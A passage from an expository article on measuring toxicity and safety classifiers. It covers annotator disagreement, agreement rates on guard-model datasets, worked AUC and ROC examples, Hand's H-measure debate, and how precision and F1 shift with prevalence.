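For example, 6 of 10 annotators might call a comment toxic. Annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time on comments in its band, which gives a flip rate of 0.176. Step 3 gives s = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65. Gordon and colleagues set aside 18 percent of the votes as noise and split the rest in this proportion, which gives 54 percent stable toxic votes and 28 percent stable non-toxic votes.

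The new labels are drawn without the noise. A classifier that calls this comment toxic therefore agrees with about 65 percent of the opinions it is scored against, and one that calls it benign agrees with about 35 percent. Under a majority label, those answers would score 100 percent and zero.

Gordon and colleagues tested a trained model, built to a popular design from the competition, and an imaginary classifier that predicts every majority label perfectly:

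| Classifier | Scored against | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Majority labels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Stable opinions | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Trained model | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Trained model | Stable opinions | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The perfect predictor flags exactly the comments that most annotators called toxic. Its recall is 0.494, so about half of all stable toxic opinions are about comments that most annotators did not call toxic. The trained model's AUC falls from 0.973 to almost the same level as the perfect predictor's, so most of the drop probably comes from disagreement among annotators rather than the model's own mistakes.

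Disagreement matters much less in image recognition, because people mostly agree on what a cat looks like. Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 small photographs that 50 people had each sorted into classes such as "cat" and "automobile". A perfect predictor of the majority label had an accuracy of 91.1 percent against the stable opinions. Such a predictor scored 99.7 percent on deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, but only 62.6 percent on rating the credibility of news articles. These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared with the AUC of 0.734, but the gap between the tasks is large.

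### How far to trust the corrected score

The scores of Gordon and colleagues' perfect predictor are an upper limit for yes-or-no decisions, because no verdict on a comment can satisfy both sides of a 65–35 split. They also treat its AUC of 0.734 as a limit, but a classifier could exceed it. The predictor outputs only 0 or 1, so it gives a comment with a 6–4 vote the same score as one that everybody found toxic. A classifier that returned the share of stable toxic opinions would rank the unanimous comment higher and get a higher AUC.

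The result also depends on how the flip rate is estimated. Many datasets have no repeat annotations, so for those Gordon and colleagues use a technique from recommender systems that predicts an annotator's vote from the votes of annotators who tend to vote similarly. On the Jigsaw data, the perfect predictor has an AUC of 0.806 with this technique and 0.697 with no correction for noise.

They checked the method on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had rated the same comment at least three times, and took the annotator's most frequent answer as the stable opinion. Correcting a test set with one answer per annotator brought its AUC 35.5 percent closer to the AUC on those stable opinions. The correction seems to leave much of the noise in place, so the AUC of 0.734 may overstate how much annotators really disagree.

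The method assumes that, within a band, every annotator has the same flip rate on every comment, and that slips from toxic to benign are as likely as the reverse. If tired annotators instead tend to click "not toxic", the method would count some of their slips as a settled view that the comment is fine.

It also gives no credit for an answer that an annotator would have accepted as a second choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds, using Civil Comments, that forcing people to pick one answer makes toxicity seem less common than it is. The choice of agreement measure also changes which language model looks like the best judge.

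Finally, the annotators may not resemble the people who use the product. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and note that giving every annotator one vote puts minorities at a disadvantage. If a comment insults a small group, its members can be outvoted in the corrected test set as well as the original.

### What readers make of a high score

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people in the United States rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating to only 15 percent of them. Exact agreement on a five-point scale is a strict test. The researchers also deliberately included many contested comments, so people would probably agree more often on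 a random sample.

The researchers also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores, and participants found only about half of the comments scored at 0.9 or higher to be toxic. The cutoff may explain some of this, since a comment counted as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". The surplus of contested comments can't explain it, because the figure covers only comments in that range of scores.

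Swearing also explains some of it. Among 100 comments that Perspective overrated the most, 82 percent contained profanity that participants didn't mind. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every rater found it harmless.

One remedy is to give each reader a personal threshold. The best single threshold on Perspective's scores predicted with 0.37 accuracy whether participants wanted to see a comment. Fitting a threshold to each person raised the average accuracy to 0.68. Each person rated only 20 comments, and the researchers seem to have fitted and tested the thresholds on the same ratings, so the real gain is probably smaller. Separate thresholds for demographic groups, such as age bands, helped much less.

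Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used the same ratings to predict how each annotator would rate a text. From the text alone, their best model was off by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the annotator's demographics, survey answers and past ratings cut the error to 0.61.

A social platform could let its users choose their own toxicity thresholds, but a chatbot operator can't let users decide whether a request for help building a bomb is blocked.

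### Can a written policy settle it?

A safety gate enforces the operator's policy, so its labels should record whether a message breaks a written rule rather than whether readers will take offense. Annotators trained on that rule may agree with each other far more than members of the public do.

The best evidence for this comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They divided 60 annotators at random into three groups and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group gave its personal opinion. Another applied detailed guidelines, and the last had only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators:

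| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made a very large difference, while the short definition had no effect. So if a benchmark's annotators worked from only a sentence or two about toxicity, its labels probably reflect their personal opinions more than a shared standard.

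Mitchell Gordon, the lead researcher on the deconvolution method, is skeptical of precise definitions. According to Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), he worries that annotators suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. This is a good objection if the benchmark is supposed to predict how users will react. An operator enforcing a policy wants annotators to set their own views aside, but users blocked by a gate still judge it by their own views, and many of them could think it was wrong even if it applied the policy perfectly.

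### Agreement on recent datasets

Several newer datasets show how well annotators agree. For *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), 12 annotators used a detailed list of hazards, and a quality team audited 10 to 15 percent of each batch. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, to chatbot responses. For *SalamahBench* (2026), annotators judged the safety of responses from Arabic language models.

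Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected hard cases from WildGuard's training data. They trained three classifiers on part of it, ran them on the rest, and kept the prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then labeled those prompts using WildGuard's harm categories, without seeing the original labels.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three annotators in each of six languages the looser question of whether a Reddit comment, read in its original thread, might be perceived as toxic, polarizing or otherwise negative.

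| Source | What annotators judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Harm in prompts | — | 0.55 |
| Rao and colleagues | Harm in responses | — | 0.50 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Safety of prompts and dialogues | About 74% | — |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Harm in borderline prompts | — | 0.55 |
| *CourtGuard* | Safety of responses | 87.7% unanimous | 0.79 |
| *SalamahBench* | Safety of Arabic responses | 85.8% | 0.71 |
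| Schouten and colleagues | Possible toxicity of comments | — | 0.32 to 0.60, average 0.42 |

Annotators agree more on the policy-based datasets than on the open question in ToxiREX, as we would expect if the reply is right. But only CourtGuard matches the agreement of 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues got with detailed guidelines, and its figure is an average over a wide range. On responses to one type of attack, Puzzler, the three annotators were unanimous only 64 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Röttger and colleagues had expected some disagreement even with detailed guidelines, because no guideline covers every case and annotators use their own judgment for the rest.

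Kappa can be low partly because some labels are much more common than others. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model gave the same label to 90.3 percent of 1,050 prompt-response pairs, yet kappa was only 0.72. A variant of kappa less sensitive to this imbalance was 0.87.

Annotators agree less often when the labels are finer. In SalamahBench, agreement fell from 85.8 to 78.1 percent when annotators had three classes instead of two. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers images as well as text, two annotators chose between allowing a message, adding a warning, sending it for review and refusing it. They agreed on 85.5 percent of 27,819 cases, so labels can be fairly consistent even for a gate with several possible actions.

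Even experts seem to need a precise rule to agree. Experts labeled the English and Dutch comments in ToxiREX and reached kappas of 0.35 and 0.32, while students reached between 0.32 and 0.60 in the other four languages. The comments differ between languages, so this is only a rough comparison.

Schouten and colleagues also re-examined 47 English comments. All three annotators had agreed on whether each comment was toxic, but they disagreed about what it implied. Many of these apparent disagreements turned out to be defensible alternative readings. Because the review covered only comments whose toxicity was agreed on, we can't tell from it how many disputes over toxicity itself were equally reasonable.

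Language models can apply a long policy more consistently than people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models given the same detailed definitions were unanimous more often than three human annotators in every category tested. But *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two of the models it compared gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of BeaverTails samples. Models may agree because they learned from similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right.

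Label disagreement matters most for the hard cases. The students in the study by Ferrao and colleagues reversed the original label on 27.5 percent of the borderline prompts, in both directions. A guard model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would agree with the students on only 72.5 percent of those prompts. The new labels were probably better, since a guard model trained on them had a slightly higher average F1 on other datasets, 0.811 against 0.800. On prompts this difficult, one guard model may score slightly higher than another only because it agrees more often with the original labelers.

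An operator can also use disagreement to decide which comments need closer review. Villate-Castillo and colleagues train a single model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Moderators then set the level of predicted disagreement at which a person reviews the comment. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so its safety classifier would usually have to pass such cases to a slower model instead.

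## What AUC computes and what it leaves out

Once every text in a benchmark has a label, even a contested one, AUC depends only on how a classifier's scores rank the texts. Suppose a classifier scores three toxic texts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four benign texts 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

To draw the ROC curve, start with a threshold above 0.9, where the gate flags nothing, and lower it past one text at a time. Each toxic text moves the curve up by a third, and each benign text moves it right by a quarter:

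| Threshold drops past | Label | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Toxic | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | Benign | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | Toxic | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | Toxic | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Benign | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Benign | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Benign | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve consists of four columns, one for each benign text, each 1/4 wide. The column for the benign text at 0.7 is 1/3 high, and the other three have height 1. The area is therefore 1/4 × (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 10/12, or 0.83.

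Counting pairs gives the same number. Three toxic and four benign texts make 12 toxic-benign pairs. The toxic text at 0.9 outscores all four benign ones, and the toxic texts at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore three, so 10 of the 12 pairs are in the right order.

The two calculations agree because the height of each column is the share of toxic texts that outscore that benign text. The area averages this share over the benign texts, which gives the chance that a random toxic text outscores a random benign one. For a large population of texts, the sum becomes an integral:

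AUC = ∫ TPR(t) f₀(t) dt = P(S₁ > S₀)

Here f₀ is the density of the benign scores, and S₁ and S₀ are the scores of a random toxic text and a random benign one. A tied pair counts as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, explained this for radiologists, with diseased and healthy patients instead of toxic and benign texts. They also pointed out that the area is the quantity statisticians already estimated with the Wilcoxon statistic, which compares the ranks of two groups.

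AUC is also the average recall when every false-positive rate is equally likely, as *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) describes it. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses it as 1 minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. In the example those rates are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, which average 1/6, so the AUC is again 5/6.

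### Two changes that leave AUC the same

Any change to the scores that preserves their order also preserves AUC. Squaring all seven scores turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.4 into 0.16, but the same 10 pairs stay in order. Researchers can therefore use AUC to compare a comment scorer with a guard model and a probe, even though a score of 0.7 may mean something different for each.

But the gate's decisions do change. With a threshold of 0.5, the original scores catch two of the three toxic texts and stop one benign text, while the squared scores catch one toxic text and stop no benign ones. An update with the same AUC could therefore change which texts a gate blocks if the gate keeps its old threshold.

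AUC also stays the same when only the prevalence changes. If we copy each benign text 100 times, there are 3 toxic and 400 benign texts, and 1,000 of the 1,200 pairs are in order. Borkan and colleagues count this among AUC's advantages for toxicity classifiers, along with its independence from any threshold. It would be awkward if a benchmark builder's choice of prevalence changed how classifiers rank.

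Prevalence matters a great deal to an operator. In the original set, a gate that flags every score of 0.4 or more flags three toxic texts and one benign text, so 75 percent of its flags are right. After the benign texts are copied, it flags three toxic texts and 100 benign ones, so only 3 percent of its flags are right, although the AUC is still 0.83.

Changing the proportion of toxic to benign texts leaves AUC unchanged only if each class still contains the same kind of text. A new platform usually brings different benign texts as well as more of them, so AUC can change.

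### What an AUC of 0.95 means at a low false-positive rate

AUC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, but a gate that blocks messages can use only the low rates at the far left of the ROC curve. A simple model shows how much the average can differ from recall at those rates. In this model, benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and toxic scores follow the same distribution shifted up by d.

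The difference between a random toxic score and a random benign score is then normal, with mean d and variance 2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard normal population below a given value. To hold the false-positive rate at α, the operator puts the threshold at z, the value that a share α of benign scores exceed. The share of toxic scores above z is

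TPR = Φ(d − z)

For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, z is 2.33, and for 0.1 percent it is 3.09. An AUC of 0.95 requires d = 2.33, so at a false-positive rate of 1 percent the threshold falls right in the middle of the toxic scores:

| AUC | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
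| 0.98 | 95% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

On the service with 1,000,000 messages a day and 10,000 violations, a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 would catch 5,000 violations and raise 9,900 false alarms. If the operator could accept only 990 false alarms, the classifier would catch about 2,200 violations. The gate in the original example, with 90 percent recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate, would need an AUC of about 0.995.

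Differences near the top of the AUC scale therefore matter more than they appear to. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, going from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the share of violations missed from 50 to 17 percent.

Real scores are rarely normally distributed, but they don't have to be, because AUC and the ROC curve depend only on the order of the scores. It is enough that some order-preserving transformation would make both distributions normal with equal spread. This is still a strong assumption, so the table is a rough guide to what an AUC might mean, not a substitute for measuring recall.

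### Equal areas, different curves

Two classifiers can have the same AUC and fail in opposite ways. Suppose classifier A scores 60 percent of toxic texts above every benign text, perhaps because they contain slurs, but can't distinguish the other 40 percent from benign texts at all. Classifier B scores 60 percent of benign texts below every toxic text, but can't distinguish the rest from toxic texts.

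```
TPR
1.0 |            B  B  B  B  B  *  *
0.9 |                     A  A
0.8 |         B  A  A  A
0.7 |      A  A
0.6 |A  A
0.5 |      B
0.4 |
0.3 |   B
0.2 |
0.1 |
0.0 |B
    +--------------------------------
     0  .1 .2 .3 .4 .5 .6 .7 .8 .9 1   FPR
     (* = both curves, to the nearest 0.1)
```

Curve A jumps to a true-positive rate of 0.6 at a false-positive rate of 0 and then climbs in a straight line to 1, so its area is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Curve B climbs in a straight line from 0 and reaches 1 at a false-positive rate of 0.4, so its area is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 0.29.

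At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, A catches 60 percent of toxic texts and B catches 2.5 percent, so B would work very poorly as a gate that blocks messages. B could still be the better first stage in front of a slower model, because it can clear 60 percent of benign texts without missing any toxic ones, whereas A can't clear a sizable share without missing some.

A classifier with any AUC below 1 can have zero recall at a sufficiently low false-positive rate. For example, if 1 percent of benign texts score higher than every toxic text and the classifier orders everything else perfectly, its AUC is 0.99, but its recall is zero at any false-positive rate below 1 percent.

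Hand expects ROC curves to cross often, because researchers usually compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best along the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives an example in which the model with the higher AUC is the worse choice. A lender has money for three loans and ten applicants, five of whom will repay. Model A has an AUC of 0.80, but one of its three top-ranked applicants will default. Model B has an AUC of 0.72, and its top three will all repay. A has the higher AUC because it orders applicants better further down the list, where the lender makes no loans. A moderation team that has time to read only the highest-scoring comments is in the same position.

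### How easy benign texts raise AUC

The choice of benign texts can change AUC far more than the choice of classifier. AUC averages over benign texts, so if we split them into groups and compute an AUC for each group against the same toxic texts, the overall AUC is the average of the group AUCs, weighted by group size.

Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.80 on hard benign texts, such as angry but acceptable arguments or quotations of abuse. The benchmark builder then adds nine times as many trivially easy ones, such as recipes and train times, which all score below every toxic text. The new AUC is

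0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.98

The classifier still gets the same share of hard pairs wrong. The easy texts also shrink the differences between classifiers. A much better classifier, with an AUC of 0.90 on the hard texts, would score 0.99 on the enlarged benchmark, so the gap between the two falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

When an AUC of 0.98 comes from easy texts, recall is also lower than the normal model suggests. All the false alarms fall on the hard tenth of the benign texts, so an overall false-positive rate of 1 percent means a rate of 10 percent on those texts. If the scores of the toxic and hard benign texts follow the normal model, recall is 46 percent, the value for an AUC of 0.80 in the first column of the table. For an AUC of 0.98, the 1 percent column gives 72 percent.

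If nine tenths of a service's benign traffic really is that easy, 0.98 is the correct AUC for that traffic. But comparing it with an AUC from a benchmark of mostly hard texts is misleading, and so is assuming that the errors are spread evenly over users. Google DeepMind's probe for cyberattack requests, for example, flagged harmless cybersecurity questions at nearly ten times the rate of ordinary short prompts.

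The simple weighted average works only because each group of benign texts is compared with the same toxic texts. When the toxic texts are also split into groups, the overall AUC also depends on pairs that match a toxic text from one group with a benign text from another. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) shows that inconsistent scores between groups can then lower the overall AUC even when the ranking within every group is good. For example, a classifier might rank comments well within a gaming forum and within a news site, but give nearly everything on the forum a higher score. Its combined AUC would be poor, although an operator who set a separate threshold for each site could filter both well.

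### Hand's objection

Hand argues that when AUC is used to measure how well classifiers make decisions, it implicitly weights false positives against false negatives differently for each classifier. His objection applies even when the benchmark matches the traffic.

His argument starts with how the best threshold depends on the loss from each kind of error. Let a false alarm have a loss of c and a miss a loss of 1 − c. If a text has probability p of being toxic, the expected loss is c(1 − p) from flagging it and (1 − c)p from allowing it. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than c, so if the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold is c. An operator who considers a miss nine times as serious as a false alarm has c = 0.1 and should flag every text with more than a 10 percent chance of being toxic.

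People evaluating a classifier often don't know c, so Hand averages over plausible values. For each c, he takes the loss at the best threshold and gives it a weight w(c):

L = ∫ [c(1 − π) FPR(c) + (1 − c)π(1 − TPR(c))] w(c) dc

Here π is the prevalence. Hand shows that if w is the distribution of the classifier's own scores, converted to probabilities, then

L = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

Ranking classifiers by AUC is thus the same as ranking them by average loss, with weights that come from each classifier's own scores. If one classifier gives many texts a probability near 0.1, its average puts most weight on the case where a miss is nine times as serious as a false alarm. If another gives many texts a probability near 0.5, its average puts most weight on the case where the two errors are equally serious. How serious a miss is depends on the service and its users, so the weights shouldn't change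 with the classifier being tested. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

He illustrates the point with two artificial ROC curves that both have an AUC of 0.75. The probability, implied by the weights, that the two errors are equally serious is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other.

Hand's alternative is the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. His default is w(c) = 6c(1 − c), a curve that peaks where the two errors are equally serious and falls to zero at the extremes. He then compares the loss with that of a classifier whose scores carry no information:

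H = 1 − L/L_max

H is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. Unlike AUC, it depends on prevalence, because the total loss from errors does.

AUC and H can rank the same curves in opposite orders. A third artificial curve has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, but an H of 0.348, while the two curves with an AUC of 0.75 have an H of only about 0.29. The third curve dips in the middle, but the dip doesn't affect H because no sensible operator would set a threshold there.

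Hand's example with real data is less striking. He compared two simple models of bank customers, with AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591. The model with the lower AUC had the higher H-measure, 0.038 against 0.035. Both models are barely better than chance and the differences are tiny, so the example shows that reversals happen but not that they often matter.

### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept the mathematics but consider it too optimistic to assume that operators always use the best threshold for their costs. Many users have never seen their classifier's ROC curve, and a threshold that was best on the validation data may not be best on new data.

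They instead pick a random text from the test set and use its score as the threshold. They draw the costs separately, with every value equally likely. If positives and negatives are equally common, the expected loss is

(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

No weight in this formula depends on the classifier, so AUC compares all classifiers on the same terms. Even a perfect classifier has an expected loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is often a bad one. Flach and colleagues also show that the H-measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that Hand's choice of weights is at least as arbitrary as uniform weights.

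The reply does answer the charge that AUC is incoherent. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, concede that the alternative derivation is correct, but they object that hardly anyone chooses thresholds this way. If every text is equally likely to supply the threshold, an operator is as likely to flag 90 percent of the texts as 1 percent. They give the example of a disease that affects one person in two million, for which no doctor would want a test that flags most of the population.

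Baranovski's version of AUC makes the assumption easy to see. It equals 1/2 plus the average of J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, with equal weight on every share of texts flagged, from none to all. The gate in the million-message example flags 1.9 percent of its traffic. Gates that flag 2 percent or less get only 2 percent of the weight in that average, and the other 98 percent goes to gates that no chatbot company would run.

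Both sides are partly right. AUC treats classifiers equally if we average over the share of texts flagged, but not if we average over the severity of errors. For a safety gate, the more serious problem is that in both sides' derivations, most of the average comes from thresholds the operator will never use.

Switching to the H-measure solves this only if the operator specifies realistically how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later revised the default so that the most likely value of c equals the prevalence. With 1 percent positives, this default gives the most weight to a miss being 99 times as serious as a false alarm. Some operators may agree with that ratio, but they should decide it for themselves.

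When the operator knows how the gate will act, Baranovski recommends comparing classifiers by J under that policy instead. J is much closer to what an operator needs, but it weights a percentage point of recall the same as a percentage point of false-positive rate. On the million messages, one point of recall is 100 violations and one point of false-positive rate is 9,900 benign messages. Baranovski suggests multiplying the false-positive rate by a factor k when the consequences of each kind of error are known. That adjustment is essential for a gate with rare positives.

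### What AUC is good for

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing a measure based on what is known about how the threshold will be set. AUC fits best when almost nothing is known. For example, a research team comparing training methods, or checking whether this week's version is better than last week's, may not yet have a service, traffic or costs in mind.

McDermott and colleagues argue for AUC in this situation. Suppose a toxic text ranks just below a benign one, and an improvement to the classifier swaps them. AUC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking the swap happens (1/12 in the seven-text example). A team with no particular use in mind has no reason to value one such correction over another. If the team knows that only the top of the ranking will matter, equal weighting becomes a drawback, and a measure such as the area under the precision-recall curve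 or a partial AUC may fit better.

AUC also suits some moderation queues. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, discuss screening, where staff can examine only a fixed share of cases. They accept AUC as coherent there because that share determines the threshold, rather than a judgment about how bad each type of error is. But AUC treats all shares as equally likely, so a team that can review 2 percent of comments would do better to count the violations in the 2 percent with the highest scores.

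For a safety gate, AUC is most useful for ruling classifiers out. Suppose an operator needs at least 90 percent recall at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. An ROC curve never falls as it moves right, so a curve that meets this requirement stays at 0.9 or higher over the remaining 99 percent of the false-positive axis, and its area is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. A classifier with an AUC of 0.87 on the operator's own traffic therefore can't meet the requirement at any threshold, and the operator can reject it without looking at the curve.

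## Rare toxic text: precision, F1 and the precision-recall curve

Unlike AUC, precision falls when toxic texts become rarer, because the classifier still wrongly flags benign texts but has fewer toxic ones to catch.

Precision depends on the gate's two rates and the prevalence π. A share π of messages are toxic, and the gate flags a share TPR of them. The remaining 1 − π are benign, and the gate flags a share FPR of those. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged message is toxic:

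precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

It is easier to see what the gate contributes if we write this as odds, the number of correct flags per false alarm:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

The gate in the million-message example has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, so it is 90 times as likely to flag a toxic message as a benign one. But at 1 percent prevalence there are 99 benign messages for every toxic one, which leaves 90 correct flags for every 99 false alarms. The table shows the same gate at four levels of prevalence:

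| Prevalence | Correct flags per million | False alarms per million | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

All four rows are the same point on the ROC curve.

At 1 percent prevalence, this gate is slightly less accurate than one that flags nothing, a result known as the accuracy paradox. Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag removes an error and each false alarm adds one, so a gate is more accurate only if its precision is above 50 percent. The gate in the table meets this standard at 10 percent prevalence but not at 1 percent, though it catches nine in ten violations in both cases. F1 avoids the paradox because a gate that flags nothing has an F1 of zero.

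### Comparing F1 across benchmarks

In the table, F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.15 even though the classifier and its threshold stay the same. F1 scores from benchmarks with different shares of positives therefore can't be compared directly.

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) stresses that the same score can also describe very different classifiers. Suppose two classifiers both have a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.90. If the first was measured on a balanced benchmark and the second at 1 percent prevalence, the first has a false positive rate of 10 percent and the second has a rate of 0.1 percent.

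Two guard models with nearly equal F1 scores on a test set can have very different scores when unsafe prompts are rarer. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan, training one version on data with 7 percent unsafe prompts and another on a balanced set. On 665 test prompts, 20 percent of them unsafe, the F1 scores were 0.965 and 0.962. The reported rates correspond to one false alarm for the first version and five for the second among 532 safe prompts. If those rates held at 1 percent prevalence, precision would be 83 percent and 51 percent, and F1 would be 0.88 and 0.67. One and five false alarms are too few to estimate a rate well, so the true gap could be quite different, and a test set like this one can barely detect a difference that would matter a great deal in use.

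Prevalence doesn't explain every gap between benchmarks. On ToxicChat, where about 7 percent of prompts are toxic, the better version's F1 was 0.645. Going from 20 to 7 percent positives at the same TPR and FPR would have lowered its F1 only to about 0.96, so nearly all of the drop must come from ToxicChat's different texts and labeling rules.

When a paper gives precision, recall and the share of positives, a reader can work backwards to the false-positive rate:

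FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision

If a classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same on data with a different prevalence of toxic text, Bayes' rule gives the precision to expect there. An F1 score alone isn't enough for this calculation, because many combinations of precision and recall produce the same F1.

### What F1 rewards

In terms of the confusion matrix,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

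where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives don't appear. If we remove 900,000 of the benign messages that the gate in the million-message example correctly let through, its F1 is still 0.62, but it now stops 9,900 of 90,000 benign messages, which is 11 percent instead of 1 percent. An operator who wants to know how often harmless messages get blocked can't learn it from F1.

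The Matthews correlation coefficient, one of the alternatives Hermary and colleagues examine, uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It still depends on prevalence, and for this gate it falls from 0.89 on balanced data to 0.65 when 1 percent of the text is toxic.

F1 also depends on which class we treat as positive. If benign messages are the positives, the same gate has an F1 of 0.99. Some researchers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which would be 0.81 here. A reader who mistook this for the F1 on toxic text would think the gate is much better than it is.

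A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This is 0.67 on a balanced benchmark, 0.82 on HateCheck, where about 69 percent of cases are positive, and 0.13 on ToxicChat. A guard model with an F1 of 0.70 on a balanced benchmark therefore scores only 0.03 higher than one that blocks every message.

In fact, flagging everything is the best way to maximize F1 when a classifier has no information at all. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give a short proof. If a classifier flags c of n texts at random, it expects to catch πc positives, so its expected F1 is

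2πc / (πn + c)

which keeps rising as c grows. Someone who tunes thresholds for F1 separately on each category of a safety policy could end up flagging everything under a rare category that the classifier has failed to learn. Lipton and colleagues found this kind of behavior when they studied the labeling of medical articles, where a classifier with no useful information about a rare label predicted it often.

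Their main result is that when scores are calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the texts scored 0.8 are toxic, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. F1 is twice the number of toxic texts flagged, divided by the sum of the number of texts flagged and the number of toxic texts. Flagging one more text, with probability s of being toxic, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if s is more than half the current F1.

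So to maximize F1, a classifier whose best F1 is 0.90 should flag texts scored 0.45 or more, and one whose best F1 is 0.20 should flag texts scored 0.10 or more. By Hand's rule for choosing a threshold from the harm of each error, the first threshold is right if a miss is 1.2 times as serious as a false alarm, and the second if it is 9 times as serious. The trade-off between the two errors therefore depends on how good the classifier is and how rare toxic text is, and an operator may well disagree with it. The threshold also never goes above 0.5, so tuning for F1 can't give the right threshold for an operator who considers blocking an innocent message worse than missing a violation.

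When a classifier is tuned for F1, its decision about one text depends on the other texts in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a text has a 10 percent chance of being positive. The classifier flags it if no other text in the batch has a higher probability. But in a large batch where every other text has a 50 percent chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the classifier does not flag the text.

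Operators can shift the balance with Fβ, which treats recall as β times as important as precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The example gate has an F2 of 0.76 and an F0.5 of 0.53. Choosing β makes the preference between recall and precision explicit, but these scores still ignore true negatives and change with prevalence.

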